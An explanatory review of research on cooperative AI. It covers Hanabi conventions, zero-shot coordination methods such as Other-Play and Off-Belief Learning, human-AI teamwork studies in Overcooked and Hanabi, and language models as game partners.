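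The hint itself shows B only the card's colour. But B can see that C holds a blue 1 that the team needs, and A could have given a hint about that card instead. A probably wouldn't use a token on the red card unless B could play it now, and the only playable red card is a 1, so B can safely play it. Because A named the colour rather than the number, B may also infer that another of its cards is probably a 1 that can't be played.

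Experienced players have a bolder move called a finesse. In the same position, A tells C, "This card is a 2." It is the red 2, but C will assume it is the white 2, which can be played next. If C plays it while the red stack is empty, the team loses a life. B, who plays before C, foresees the mistake and wonders why A would cause it. The hint makes sense only if B holds the red 1 and it is the card players would expect, such as the one B drew last. B plays that card without having been told anything about it, C plays the red 2, and the team scores two points from one hint token.

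This reasoning can be written as a rule of probability. Let *h* be a hand that a player might be holding and *a* an action that a partner has just taken. Then

P(*h* after seeing *a*) ∝ P(*h*) × π(*a* | *h*),

where π(*a* | *h*) is the probability that the partner's policy leads to *a* when the partner sees *h*, and ∝ means "is proportional to". In the first example, π is close to zero for any hand in which the red card can't be played, so B can rule those hands out. A trained network does not have to calculate this explicitly, but its responses to hints reflect the partners it trained with. With a new partner, it is in effect using the wrong π.

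### Good conventions do not mix

A convention is an arbitrary agreement about what an action signals. Suppose a pair of players used the five colours to send five messages, such as "play your newest card" and "discard your oldest". They could match messages to colours in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. If every colour is equally available, all 120 codes are equally good, and each is an equilibrium because a player who changes code alone only causes confusion. Two pairs that chose their codes separately and at random would have a one in 120 chance of choosing the same one.

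In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, the equilibria are interchangeable. Every equilibrium has the same value, *v*, to the first player. The first player's strategy from any equilibrium guarantees at least *v*, and the second player's strategy from any other limits the first player to at most *v*, so the two strategies together give exactly *v*.

Some equilibria are also bad for everyone. If neither player sends signals or looks for them, neither gains by starting alone. Learning agents can get stuck there because a new signal brings no reward until the partner learns to respond to it. When Bard and colleagues trained 50 two-player agents separately with the same settings, about a third were stuck below 15 points.

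### The Hanabi Challenge

Bard and colleagues published their first results in 2019, including scores for two general-purpose learners, ACHA and Rainbow. ACHA, the stronger of the two, used a training method from the same family as the capture-the-flag agents', but a single network played every hand. It trained for 20 billion turns, while Rainbow trained for 100 million. The table compares the two learners' average scores with those of two hand-written programs.

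| Agent | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACHA (learned) | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
| Rainbow (learned) | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| SmartBot (hand-written) | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 |
| WTFWThat (hand-written) | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |

A more specialised learner called BAD, which tracks what everyone can infer from each action, scored 23.92 with two players, the best result at the time. With more players, the hand-written programs were ahead.

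WTFWThat gets its scores by using a trick from mathematical puzzles about coloured hats. In a simple version for five players, the player giving a hint chooses one of four teammates and either a colour or a number, giving eight possible signals. A fixed rule assigns each teammate's hand a number from 0 to 7. Suppose the four numbers are 3, 5, 0 and 6. They add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 8, so the player gives signal 6. The teammate whose number is 5 can see the other three hands and knows that their numbers add up to 9. That teammate's own number must be 5, because adding any other number from 0 to 7 to 9 would leave a different remainder. All four teammates can learn something about their own cards this way from one hint. To someone who doesn't know the code, it looks like an odd hint about one player's hand.

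Bard and colleagues tested ten of the best ACHA agents from separate runs in pairs. Each agent scored 20 or more with a copy of itself. Scores fell sharply when different agents played together, and some agents got practically zero with every other agent. One agent used colour hints to tell its partner that it could probably discard its fourth card, while another used the different colours to indicate which card to play. The results were similar with four players.

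The scoring rule exaggerates the drop, because a pair that loses its third life scores zero even if it has already played several cards correctly. Losing all three lives is still a real failure, since a cautious player can avoid it.

Separate training runs can produce compatible codes. The Rainbow agents learned nearly the same strategy every time, mostly using number hints to signal that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Rainbow had no memory beyond the last action, which limited the codes it could learn. Rainbow also scored lower than ACHA.

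### Search nearly solved self-play

Later in 2019, Lerer, Hu and colleagues raised the two-player average score to 24.61 in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*. Their method, SPARTA, starts from a blueprint, a policy that both players know. One player keeps a list of all the hands it might be holding and updates their probabilities after each action by the rule above, with the blueprint as π. On its turn, it tries each legal action in simulated games that start from hands drawn from the list. After that action, both players follow the blueprint to the end of the game. The player then takes the action with the best average score.

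If both players search in this way, each wrongly assumes that the other is still following the blueprint. Lerer and colleagues found that players who searched independently scored poorly. In their full method, a player therefore repeats its partner's search for every hand the partner might have seen, to find which hands would have led to the partner's action. At the start of a game there can be nearly 10 million such hands, so the players delay this calculation until later hints have shortened the list.

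The learned blueprint scored 24.08 on its own, 24.53 when one player searched and 24.61 when both did. The share of perfect games rose from 56% to 75.5%, while experienced players guessed that the best human pairs might manage 60–70%. An average of 25 is impossible because some shuffles can't be won, so there was little room left to improve. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) reached 24.62 with a more efficient search. For three to five players, *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists the best averages as 24.83, 24.96 and 24.94, all from WTFWThat with SPARTA.

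SPARTA does not help an agent play with an unfamiliar partner, because its search assumes perfect knowledge of the partner's policy. Lerer and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for robots that one company has built to work together. With an unknown partner, the search would rely on a wrong model of how the partner plays.

### Cross-play and zero-shot coordination

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) made cooperation with strangers a separate research problem. In zero-shot coordination, designers may agree on a learning method in advance, but each trains an agent separately, and the agents have to cooperate the first time they meet. Cars from different manufacturers, for example, have to do this when they meet on the road.

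Researchers measure this by cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. If J(*i*, *j*) is the average score when agent *i* takes the first seat and agent *j* the second, then

cross-play score of *i* and *j* = ½ [J(*i*, *j*) + J(*j*, *i*)].

Comparing self-play with cross-play is inexpensive because it needs no human players. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) describes a large gap between the two as a recognised sign of poor coordination.

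### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without talking. If they pull the same one, both receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. The levers have no labels that both players know, so the players can't tell apart the nine with a reward of 1.

In self-play, an agent settles on one of the nine levers worth 1 and always earns 1 with its own copy. A separately trained agent has probably settled on a different one. The two match one time in nine, so they earn 0.11 on average. The lever worth 0.9 looks worse, but it is the only one that both players can single out, and if both pull it they earn 0.9 every time.

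Other-Play leads agents to this choice by shuffling everything that is interchangeable. Let φ be a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the levers that pay 1. Self-play looks for the policy π with the highest J(π, π). Other-Play looks for the one with the highest

average over all φ of J(π, φ(π)),

where φ(π) is the same policy applied to the relabelled game. Suppose an agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability *q*. Shuffling spreads its partner's remaining choices evenly over the other nine, whichever of them the policy prefers, so the expected payoff is

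0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9.

This is 0.11 at *q* = 0, 0.9 at *q* = 1, and below 0.9 everywhere in between. Preferring one of the nine levers over the others no longer helps.

Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, but its numbers aren't, because cards must be played in numerical order. At the start of each training game, Other-Play randomly relabels the colours separately for each player, so a card that is blue to one player may be red to the other. A code in which blue means "discard your first card" then fails in training, as it would with an unfamiliar partner.

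Hu and colleagues trained SAD, the learning method behind SPARTA's best blueprint, with and without Other-Play. They also trained each version with and without an extra task, predicting whether each of the agent's own cards was playable or safe to discard. For each of the four combinations, they trained 12 agents using four network designs.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
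| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents' self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't show how well an agent will play with others. In one SAD pair, an agent used a hint of the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner read it as "play your second". Other-Play removed such codes and barely lowered self-play scores. But the prediction task, designed specifically for Hanabi, helped slightly more when used alone. Hu and colleagues think it encouraged agents to rely on what they knew about their cards.

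The size of the gap also depends on how different the partners are. Hu and colleagues picked one of the best earlier self-play agents for its good cross-play, and it scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training. The 2.52 comes from pairs that often had different network designs as well. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how well such methods handle differences in implementation.

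Hu and colleagues tried training Hanabi agents with a varied population, a method that had worked in capture the flag, but it did not produce high cross-play scores. They point out that it would also fail in the lever game. No agent in a population of self-play agents ever pulls the 0.9 lever, so a learner trained with that population has no reason to pull it.

### Objections to Other-Play

Other-Play shuffles the card colours during training, but agents can still learn conventions that treat all colours alike, because shuffling doesn't affect such conventions. One agent trained this way used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which a partner it had not trained with would have no way to guess.

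Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show that separately trained agents can fail to coordinate even when they all use Other-Play. In their example, two players choose between two identical levers, twice. A match earns 1 and a mismatch costs 1, and each player sees the other's first choice before the second round. They can only match by chance in the first round. If they do, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't, they have to choose at random again. Either rule earns an average total of 0.5, the most that Other-Play can achieve, so separate training runs may learn different rules. When a player who repeats is paired with one who switches, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the average total falls to −0.5. Treutlein and colleagues suspect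 that such ties explain part of the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play scores for SAD with Other-Play.

Treutlein and colleagues also found a solution, in which every designer trains several policies and picks one using the same tie-breaking formula. They proved that this is optimal under a formal version of the rules that Hu and colleagues had set. But the formula can be arbitrary. In the experiments it was a network with random parameters that all the designers shared, which is a convention agreed in advance. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the definition of zero-shot coordination was at fault. They proposed that designers should share only general ideas, not code or random numbers, and admitted that the distinction is vague.

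Another limitation of Other-Play is that people must specify the game's symmetries, the relabellings that leave it unchanged. This is easy for Hanabi's colours, but finding symmetries in an unfamiliar problem is computationally hard. Many real tasks may also have few exact symmetries, and *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that this limits how well Other-Play can do. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) replaces the given symmetries with learned ones, chosen because they preserve the expected score. Agents trained with 11 of these did better in cross-play than agents trained with all 120 recolourings.

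Other-Play is the right choice only if the partner uses it too. An ordinary self-play agent never pulls the 0.9 lever, so an Other-Play agent paired with it would earn nothing. An agent that picked at random among the other nine levers would earn 0.11 on average.

### Off-Belief Learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, try to prevent arbitrary codes by changing the π in the rule for interpreting a partner's action. In self-play, this π is the policy that the agents are still learning, so signals and their interpretations develop together and can become arbitrary. In Off-Belief Learning, an agent interprets all past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, but plans on the assumption that both players will follow the new policy π₁ from now on.

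The simplest π₀ acts at random. Its choices don't depend on what it sees, so if it says that a card is green, its partner learns only that the card is green. An agent that interprets actions this way can still give useful hints, because its partner will make sensible use of the facts.

A small game illustrates the difference. Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, but Bob can't. Alice can turn on a light, end the game for 1 point, or remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, which loses 5 points. Bob then either guesses, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or gives up for 0.5 points.

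Agents trained by self-play use the light, which loses them no points. "On" comes to mean cat in half the training runs and dog in the other half. Each agent always scores 10 with a copy of itself, but agents from different runs score 10 or −10 together about equally often. An Off-Belief Learning agent in Bob's place treats the light as if a random player had operated it. A guess is then worth 0 on average, so Bob gives up for 0.5. For Alice, using the light is worth 0.5, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5. All the separately trained Off-Belief Learning agents removed the barrier and scored 5 together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a version of this game and found that leading models often chose the light and disagreed about its meaning.

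In an older approach called a cognitive hierarchy, an agent learns the best response to a partner who acts at random throughout the game, in future moves as well as past ones. If the agent removed the barrier, Bob would choose among his three options at random and the pair would average −4.8 points, so the agent ends the game for 1 point instead.

Off-Belief Learning also avoids ties. Hu and colleagues proved that a given π₀ leads to exactly one π₁, and the reason is easiest to see by working backwards. With past actions interpreted through π₀, the value of each possible last move is fixed. That fixes the value of the move before it, and so on back to the start. The formula that turns values into probabilities,

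π₁(*a*) ∝ e^(Q(*a*)/T),

gives equally good actions the same probability. Here Q(*a*) is the expected future score after action *a*, and T is a small positive number that sets how strongly the agent prefers better actions.

Repeating the training can then bring conventions back in a controlled way. The level-1 policy becomes the π₀ for level 2, the level-2 policy becomes the π₀ for level 3, and so on. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner shares useful facts, as a level-1 agent would. If the partner passes up a move that seems good, the level-2 agent can infer that the partner has seen a reason against it. Hu and colleagues trained five separate agents at each level and compared them with Other-Play agents that used the same network design.

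| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

With three players, level 4 scored 23.02 in cross-play and Other-Play 17.36.

The level-1 result helps explain why earlier agents failed. Level-1 agents use no conventions, yet they averaged nearly 21 points, only about 3 fewer than level-4 agents. They knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards they played, and most of the others were safe to play whatever their colour. Two strangers who took every hint literally would therefore do well. Since the lack of a shared code lowers the score by only a few points, a pair of SAD agents that averages 2.52 does badly mainly because each agent acts on codes that its partner isn't using.

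Off-Belief Learning needs no list of symmetries, but its proof covers only games in which players take turns. If two players act at the same moment, a designer has to impose an order on their moves, and that order can change the result. Separate runs also diverged from each other at the higher levels of the cat-and-dog game, because some situations came up too rarely for the agents to learn them well. People can adapt to a partner during a game, but these agents don't. Designers also have to agree on π₀, and presumably on the number of levels.

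### Simpler routes to the same result

Other researchers have since matched or beaten these scores with simpler methods. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) revisited a method in which each level learns the best response to the level below. It had done badly in the Other-Play study but became competitive when they trained all the levels at the same time.

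*High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) used ordinary self-play with an unusually large bonus for randomness. The bonus is a constant α times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the possible actions. With α = 0.01, agents had the best self-play scores but very low cross-play scores. With α = 0.05, their self-play scores were slightly lower, but their two-player cross-play scores were higher than those of Off-Belief Learning. This may be because the bonus rewards an agent for using equally good signals equally often, which keeps it from settling on one of them as part of an arbitrary code. Training took more than 40 hours on one graphics card, compared with more than 240 for six levels of Off-Belief Learning.

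*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) also used plain self-play, but gave the network a text description of the game. Agents from separate runs scored about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. So self-play doesn't have to produce private codes, although the usual versions do.

These high cross-play scores come from pairing agents trained by the same method. When Hu and colleagues instead paired their level-4 agents with an Other-Play agent that signalled mainly by number, the average score fell from 23.76 to 14.46.

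## Which agents can cooperate with people and other unfamiliar partners?

People don't learn by any of the methods that give Hanabi agents high cross-play scores, so researchers have tested agents with human partners, with programs that imitate people, and in mixed teams of language models. Agents trained only with copies of themselves usually did badly with people or with programs that imitate them. Off-Belief Learning agents did well with human-like partners in Hanabi without having trained on human games. But people didn't always like playing with the agents they scored well with.

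### Overcooked with human partners

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why skill in competitive games may not carry over to teamwork. An agent that expects perfect play can only gain from an opponent's mistakes in a zero-sum game, but it loses from a partner's mistakes when the two share a payoff. In the paper's zero-sum example, the agent chooses a move worth 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the common-payoff example, the agent chooses a move that gives both players 8 points if its partner picks the best option, but only 1 each if the partner makes a mistake.

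They tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a commercial video game about cooks who share a kitchen. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it for 20 points. Both can see the whole kitchen. The hard part is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way.

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. For each kitchen, they trained two networks to imitate the players, each on half of the data. One network became a training partner for a new agent, and the other was a human proxy, which stood in for a human partner in tests. Agents trained by self-play, or in a population like the one in capture the flag, did very well with copies of themselves. When paired with the proxy, they struggled to match a network that only imitated people. The agent trained with the first network did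 much better with the proxy.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each played in all five kitchens with one of the three kinds of agent. Teams with the agent trained with a human model scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied for the highest score in the other two. In some cases, these teams also outscored pairs of people.

The agent trained with a human model had a smaller lead when paired with people than with the proxy, probably because people adapt. In one kitchen, the self-play agents kept trying to carry soup along one route even when somebody was standing in the way. A person can work this out and move aside, but the proxy never learned to. In another kitchen, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while their human partner filled the other. The agent trained with a human model used both pots.

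Imitation networks also act more randomly than self-play agents, so training with one might teach an agent to cope with more situations. Carroll and colleagues doubt this is the whole explanation, because the population agents also had varied partners and still did badly. But training partners can vary in more useful ways than those did. Fictitious co-play, which trains cooking agents with partners of different habits and skill, is meant to provide this benefit without human data.

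Even those varied partners all want the highest score, while a person may have other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. A fictitious co-play agent ignored this plan and added onions, which made the soup worthless. To help such a person, an agent would also need to practise with partners whose preferences lower the score.

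A later method, CoMeDi, trains with partners chosen to follow different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested it and three other agents with 25 people in one small, ring-shaped kitchen. CoMeDi was the only agent whose teams scored higher on average than people did with an expert human partner, though the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045).

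### Score and preference in Hanabi

Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), measured both scores and people's opinions of their partners. They had 29 adults play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, the hand-written program. The order varied, and nobody knew which partner was which.

Scores with the two partners did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but a real difference could have gone undetected because there were only 29 participants and their scores varied widely. Scores improved from the first set of games to the second, which suggests that people were adapting here too.

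Participants' preference for SmartBot was much clearer. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand and considered it the better player. Only mental workload showed no clear difference, and some people found the Other-Play agent undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." The 19 participants who called themselves experienced rated the Other-Play agent much lower than the ten novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same.

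Three participants scored 24 in a game with the Other-Play agent, but all three still expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them scored a total of 70 points in three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot. Practice can't explain that difference, because this person played with the Other-Play agent first.

Other-Play prepares an agent for partners trained the same way. Experienced Hanabi players rely instead on familiar conventions, which they often agree on before a game and discuss afterwards. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts dislike a partner whose behaviour makes this knowledge useless; novices have fewer expectations about how a partner will play.

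Agents trained with Other-Play seemed to cooperate better with people than agents trained with ordinary self-play. In a small earlier test by Hu and colleagues, people averaged 15.8 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.2 with a SAD agent trained to predict its own cards. Each person played only one game with each agent, and the test used two shuffles of the deck.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) tested more Hanabi agents in a larger experiment with 241 people, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. Off-Belief Learning agents were among the best rated, so people evidently don't object to learned partners as such. They may have disliked the Other-Play agent's unfamiliar signals, which Off-Belief Learning is designed to avoid. The team's score was again a poor predictor of which agents people preferred.

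The 2021 experiment did not include human partners for comparison. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes one that did, in which 94 people played two games with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent derived from human play, and a learned agent that had trained with the rule-based one. The researchers used these games and two other studies, with 409 participants in all, to develop questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems.

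### OpenAI Five's mixed teams

After the match against OG in April 2019, OpenAI also showed its Dota 2 agents playing alongside people. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, well-known figures from the game played on teams of two people and three agents. The agents had trained only with copies of themselves. OpenAI had considered such a match in 2018 but assumed the agents would need special training, and was surprised by how well they did without it.

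The evidence is mostly what players said afterwards. Testers told OpenAI that they felt supported, learned from the agents and had fun. Sheever, one of the guests, said of a hero controlled by an agent, "my Viper gave his life for me at some point." The training rewards allowed for such a sacrifice. A hero lost a point for dying, but once the team shared all its rewards, each agent lost the same amount whichever hero died. An agent therefore had no reason to save its own hero ahead of a more valuable teammate. If it had learned to protect teammates controlled by copies of itself, it could have protected Sheever's hero in the same way. But this was one death in one game, and the agent may have misjudged a fight.

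OpenAI described its agents' ability to cooperate with people as "rudimentary". Carroll and colleagues point out that teams of humans and agents in Dota 2 and capture the flag may do well because of the agents' individual skill. A Dota 2 team with three heroes controlled by such strong agents could win even if its two human players got little help from them.

OpenAI opened the cooperative mode to the public for four days, and WIN.gg reported that 18,689 people took part. This would have been a large sample for a study of teamwork, but the human evaluation that Berner and colleagues published covers only games against people.

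### Human proxies for Hanabi

Tests with people are slow. In a study by Siu and colleagues, seven games, including one for practice, took each participant up to two and a half hours. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues) replaces people with human proxies, agents that stand in for them and were trained on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, 147,621 in total.

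Imitation alone wasn't enough. Networks trained to predict people's moves did not know what to do in situations missing from the data, and they lost all three lives in 11–18% of their two-player games and 66–76% of their three-player games. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore continued their training by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human play. Training minimised

(1 − λ) × L + λ × D,

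where L is the usual reinforcement learning loss, which is lower for play that earns more reward, and D measures how far the proxy's action probabilities have moved from those of the imitation network. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. AlphaStar's designers used a similar penalty for the same purpose. The finished proxies lost all their lives in fewer than 1% of games and averaged 22.76 points with two players.

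Dizdarević and colleagues checked that the proxies still played like people. In games kept out of training, the two-player proxies' most likely move matched the person's 63% of the time, and the person's move was among their top four of about 20 moves 95% of the time. The original imitation networks had predicted 66% and 71% of moves correctly, so the extra training made the proxies slightly less accurate. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did. When people played a card, they had been told, on average, less than one of the two facts about it (its colour and its number). The proxies' average was almost the same, so they too relied heavily on what hints implied.

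Researchers can't download the proxies. They register an agent in advance and get one evaluation of 1,000 games over the internet, which prevents them from tuning the agent to its test partners. For training, they may use 3,079 published games, of which 1,858 are for two players. The two-player results were:

| Agent | Human games used in training | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
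| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Trained with a model of human play | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Imitation, then self-play | 1,858 | 12.76 | 15 |
| Plain self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told human conventions | None specific to the test | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None specific to the test | 5.43 | 0 |
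| Imitation only | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 |

Off-Belief Learning came within two points of the proxies' own average, even though it uses no human games and level-4 agents had done much worse with an Other-Play agent. The method may do well with the proxies because people's conventions mostly build on useful facts about the cards, and Off-Belief Learning also starts from such facts.

Human data helped when there was enough of it. The agent in the second row learned by the method Carroll and colleagues had used for Overcooked. When Dizdarević and colleagues gave it an imitation partner trained on the full collection of games, it averaged 22.59, almost the same as the proxies. The proxies had learned from those games too, so this agent had practised with a partner very similar to the one it was tested with.

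Fictitious co-play, which had worked with people in Overcooked, did much worse in Hanabi, even with 144 training partners taken from four stages of each of 36 self-play runs. Hanabi players have to know what a partner's hint means, whereas Overcooked players can see where a partner is going. The 36 runs may not have produced any hint conventions like the ones people use.

### What a proxy cannot show about people

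The proxies respond to a partner's earlier moves within a game, but they don't learn from one game to the next. Experiments in Overcooked and Hanabi suggest that people do, so a proxy can make an agent with odd habits look worse than it would after several games with a patient person. A proxy can also make an agent look better, because people may get frustrated or stop trying after the agent ignores several hints, while a proxy won't. Tests with proxies also can't show which partners people prefer.

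The proxies also represent a particular group of people. All the games they trained on follow the H-group conventions, a collection of strategies that players on hanab.live learn and combine. Someone new to the game doesn't know these conventions, so an agent might play well with the proxies but confuse a beginner, or the reverse.

Dizdarević and colleagues leave games between the proxies and real people to future work. For now, the evidence that the proxies are good substitutes for people comes from their moves and from how well they play with the imitation networks. The evidence would be more convincing if several agents' scores with the proxies also put them in the same order as their scores with human partners.

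### Language models as partners

DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason before answering, had no training in Hanabi and was given a description of the game in words. Telling it the human conventions raised its average score in two-player games from 5.43 to 9.91. In three-player games, it averaged 14.38 without the conventions and 14.62 with them, slightly more than any other agent tested, although the Off-Belief Learning agent played only the two-player version. Dizdarević and colleagues ran 100 evaluation games for the model instead of 1,000, so its averages are less certain.

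*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 language models cooperated with other language models in teams of two to five, with ten games for each team size. In most tests, teams were made up of separate copies of the same model. Models trained to reason generally averaged more than 13 points, while the others averaged less than 10. The best models averaged about 15 to 18, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people.

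These scores depended on how much of the game the software tracked for the models. In one version, the prompt listed what each card could still be and asked the model to estimate probabilities. In a harder version, the model had to work out such facts itself and write notes for its next turn. OpenAI's o3 scored about 1.2 points lower in the harder version, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 3.7 points lower. Some of the failures therefore came from losing track of the game rather than misunderstanding a partner.

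Training on Hanabi helped as well. Ramesh and colleagues had a model rate the possible moves in recorded games and used the ratings to train a small model with 4 billion parameters. Its average score more than doubled, rising by 7.5 points to within about three points of o4-mini's.

Ramesh and colleagues also mixed two models in a team. When the models kept their own notes, teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored between these levels, so their scores did not collapse as those of self-play agents did. In the five-player game, replacing one o4-mini with Grok 3 Mini raised the score by about 1.7 points.

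Ramesh and colleagues write that cross-play performance "scales smoothly with model capability", but their evidence comes from a single pair of models, and the mixed teams never had more than one Grok 3 Mini. Two other models might have incompatible habits, as Hayler and colleagues found in the cat-and-dog game.

Players that use few private signals also avoid a collapse more easily, as the level-1 Off-Belief Learning agents showed. If the two language models mostly took hints at face value, they would have little to misunderstand about each other, and their low scores would come from errors in reasoning and memory. In that case, the mixed teams would be encouraging evidence that the models are compatible, but not that they cooperate skillfully.

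Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-HANABI*, tested more directly whether models understood one another. Fourteen models played five-player games. Each time a player gave a hint, it recorded its reason and predicted how the recipient would interpret the hint. The recipient recorded its actual interpretation, and another language model judged how well these statements matched.

The models were better at interpreting hints than at predicting how a teammate would interpret theirs. Understanding a teammate's reason for a hint was also more closely correlated with the game score (r = 0.76) than predicting the teammate's interpretation was (r = 0.58). Liang and colleagues conclude that developers should work on models' ability to interpret hints. The correlations only weakly support that advice, because a generally stronger model is likely to play better and interpret hints better, even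 if one doesn't cause the other.

The models in these Hanabi studies date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what models released since then can do.

### Why scores from different studies do not compare

The same model can look hopeless or fairly competent depending on the study. Ramesh and colleagues compared their result for DeepSeek-R1 with that of an earlier benchmark, SPIN-Bench. With the results from the other two studies, the scores out of 25 are:

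| Study | Players | Partners | DeepSeek-R1's average | Score when a team loses all its lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* | 2 | A human proxy | 5.43, or 9.91 with conventions | Zero |
| SPIN-Bench | 2 | Copies of itself | 6 | Cards played so far |
| Ramesh and colleagues | 2 | Copies of itself | 14.2 | Cards played so far |
| Liang and colleagues | 5 | Copies of itself | 7.5 | Cards played so far |

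Liang and colleagues reported a score of 30 on a 100-point scale, equivalent to 7.5 out of 25. Readers who miss the change of scale might think the score exceeds the maximum of 25.

How lost games are scored makes a large difference. A team that has played 15 cards correctly when it loses its last life scores 15 under one rule and zero under the other. In the test with human proxies, DeepSeek-R1's median score was zero even when it was given the conventions, so it scored zero in at least half its games. Since its average was 9.91, the remaining games must have averaged about 20 points or more. It often lost all three lives, but when it didn't, it did about as well as the better agents in the table of proxy results.

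Other-Play shows a milder version of the same pattern. Its median score was 19, so half its games scored at least 19, and the other half must have averaged less than 9 to bring the overall average down to 13.91. Other-Play ranks well ahead of fictitious co-play by median, but their averages are almost equal.

Both ways of scoring are valid. The zero rule rewards players who are careful with their last life, while counting the cards helps distinguish between weak players, who would otherwise nearly all score zero. Researchers could avoid the dispute by publishing both scores and the share of games lost.

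The scoring rule doesn't explain the gap between 6 and 14.2, because Ramesh and colleagues describe SPIN-Bench as counting the cards too. They attribute the gap to unstable evaluation methods and note that the number of games and the shuffles used in SPIN-Bench were not published. The prompt also affects scores. When Grok 3 Mini played the same five-player deal ten times with each prompt, it averaged 12.2 with minimal information, 14.5 with the SPIN-Bench prompt and 16.1 with the most detailed one.

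The average human score in Hanabi also depends on which games are counted. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs on hanab.live. The two-player games published with the human proxies average 23.37, although they come from the same website. None of those published games scored zero, and the lowest score was 13. A two-player agent that averages 16 is therefore either one point or about seven points behind people, depending on which human games a researcher chooses.

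## How strong were the agents, and were the matches with people fair?

Speed and accurate aim matter a great deal in Dota 2, StarCraft II and capture the flag, but don't help in Hanabi. In the first three games, agents can therefore beat people through speed and information as well as strategy. Under the conditions of their matches, the agents reached professional level in Dota 2 and StarCraft II and clearly beat experienced players in capture the flag. Tests with weakened agents suggest that speed and aim explain only part of these results. However, most people played the agents only once or a few times, and two testers who had longer to practise did better.

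### What the agents saw and how fast they acted

The agents used quite different interfaces:

| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar, October 2019 | Capture-the-flag agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they received | Game data on everything the team could see | Game data, complete only inside a movable camera view | A picture of 84 × 84 pixels |
| Reaction time | 217 ms on average | A delay of about 110 ms, plus the wait until the agent's next look at the game | 258 ms |
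| Most actions allowed | 7.5 a second for each hero | 22 in any five seconds | 15 a second |
| Changes to the game | 17 of 117 heroes, some items removed, scripts for purchases | None, but only four of the seven maps in use | Research version with new maps |

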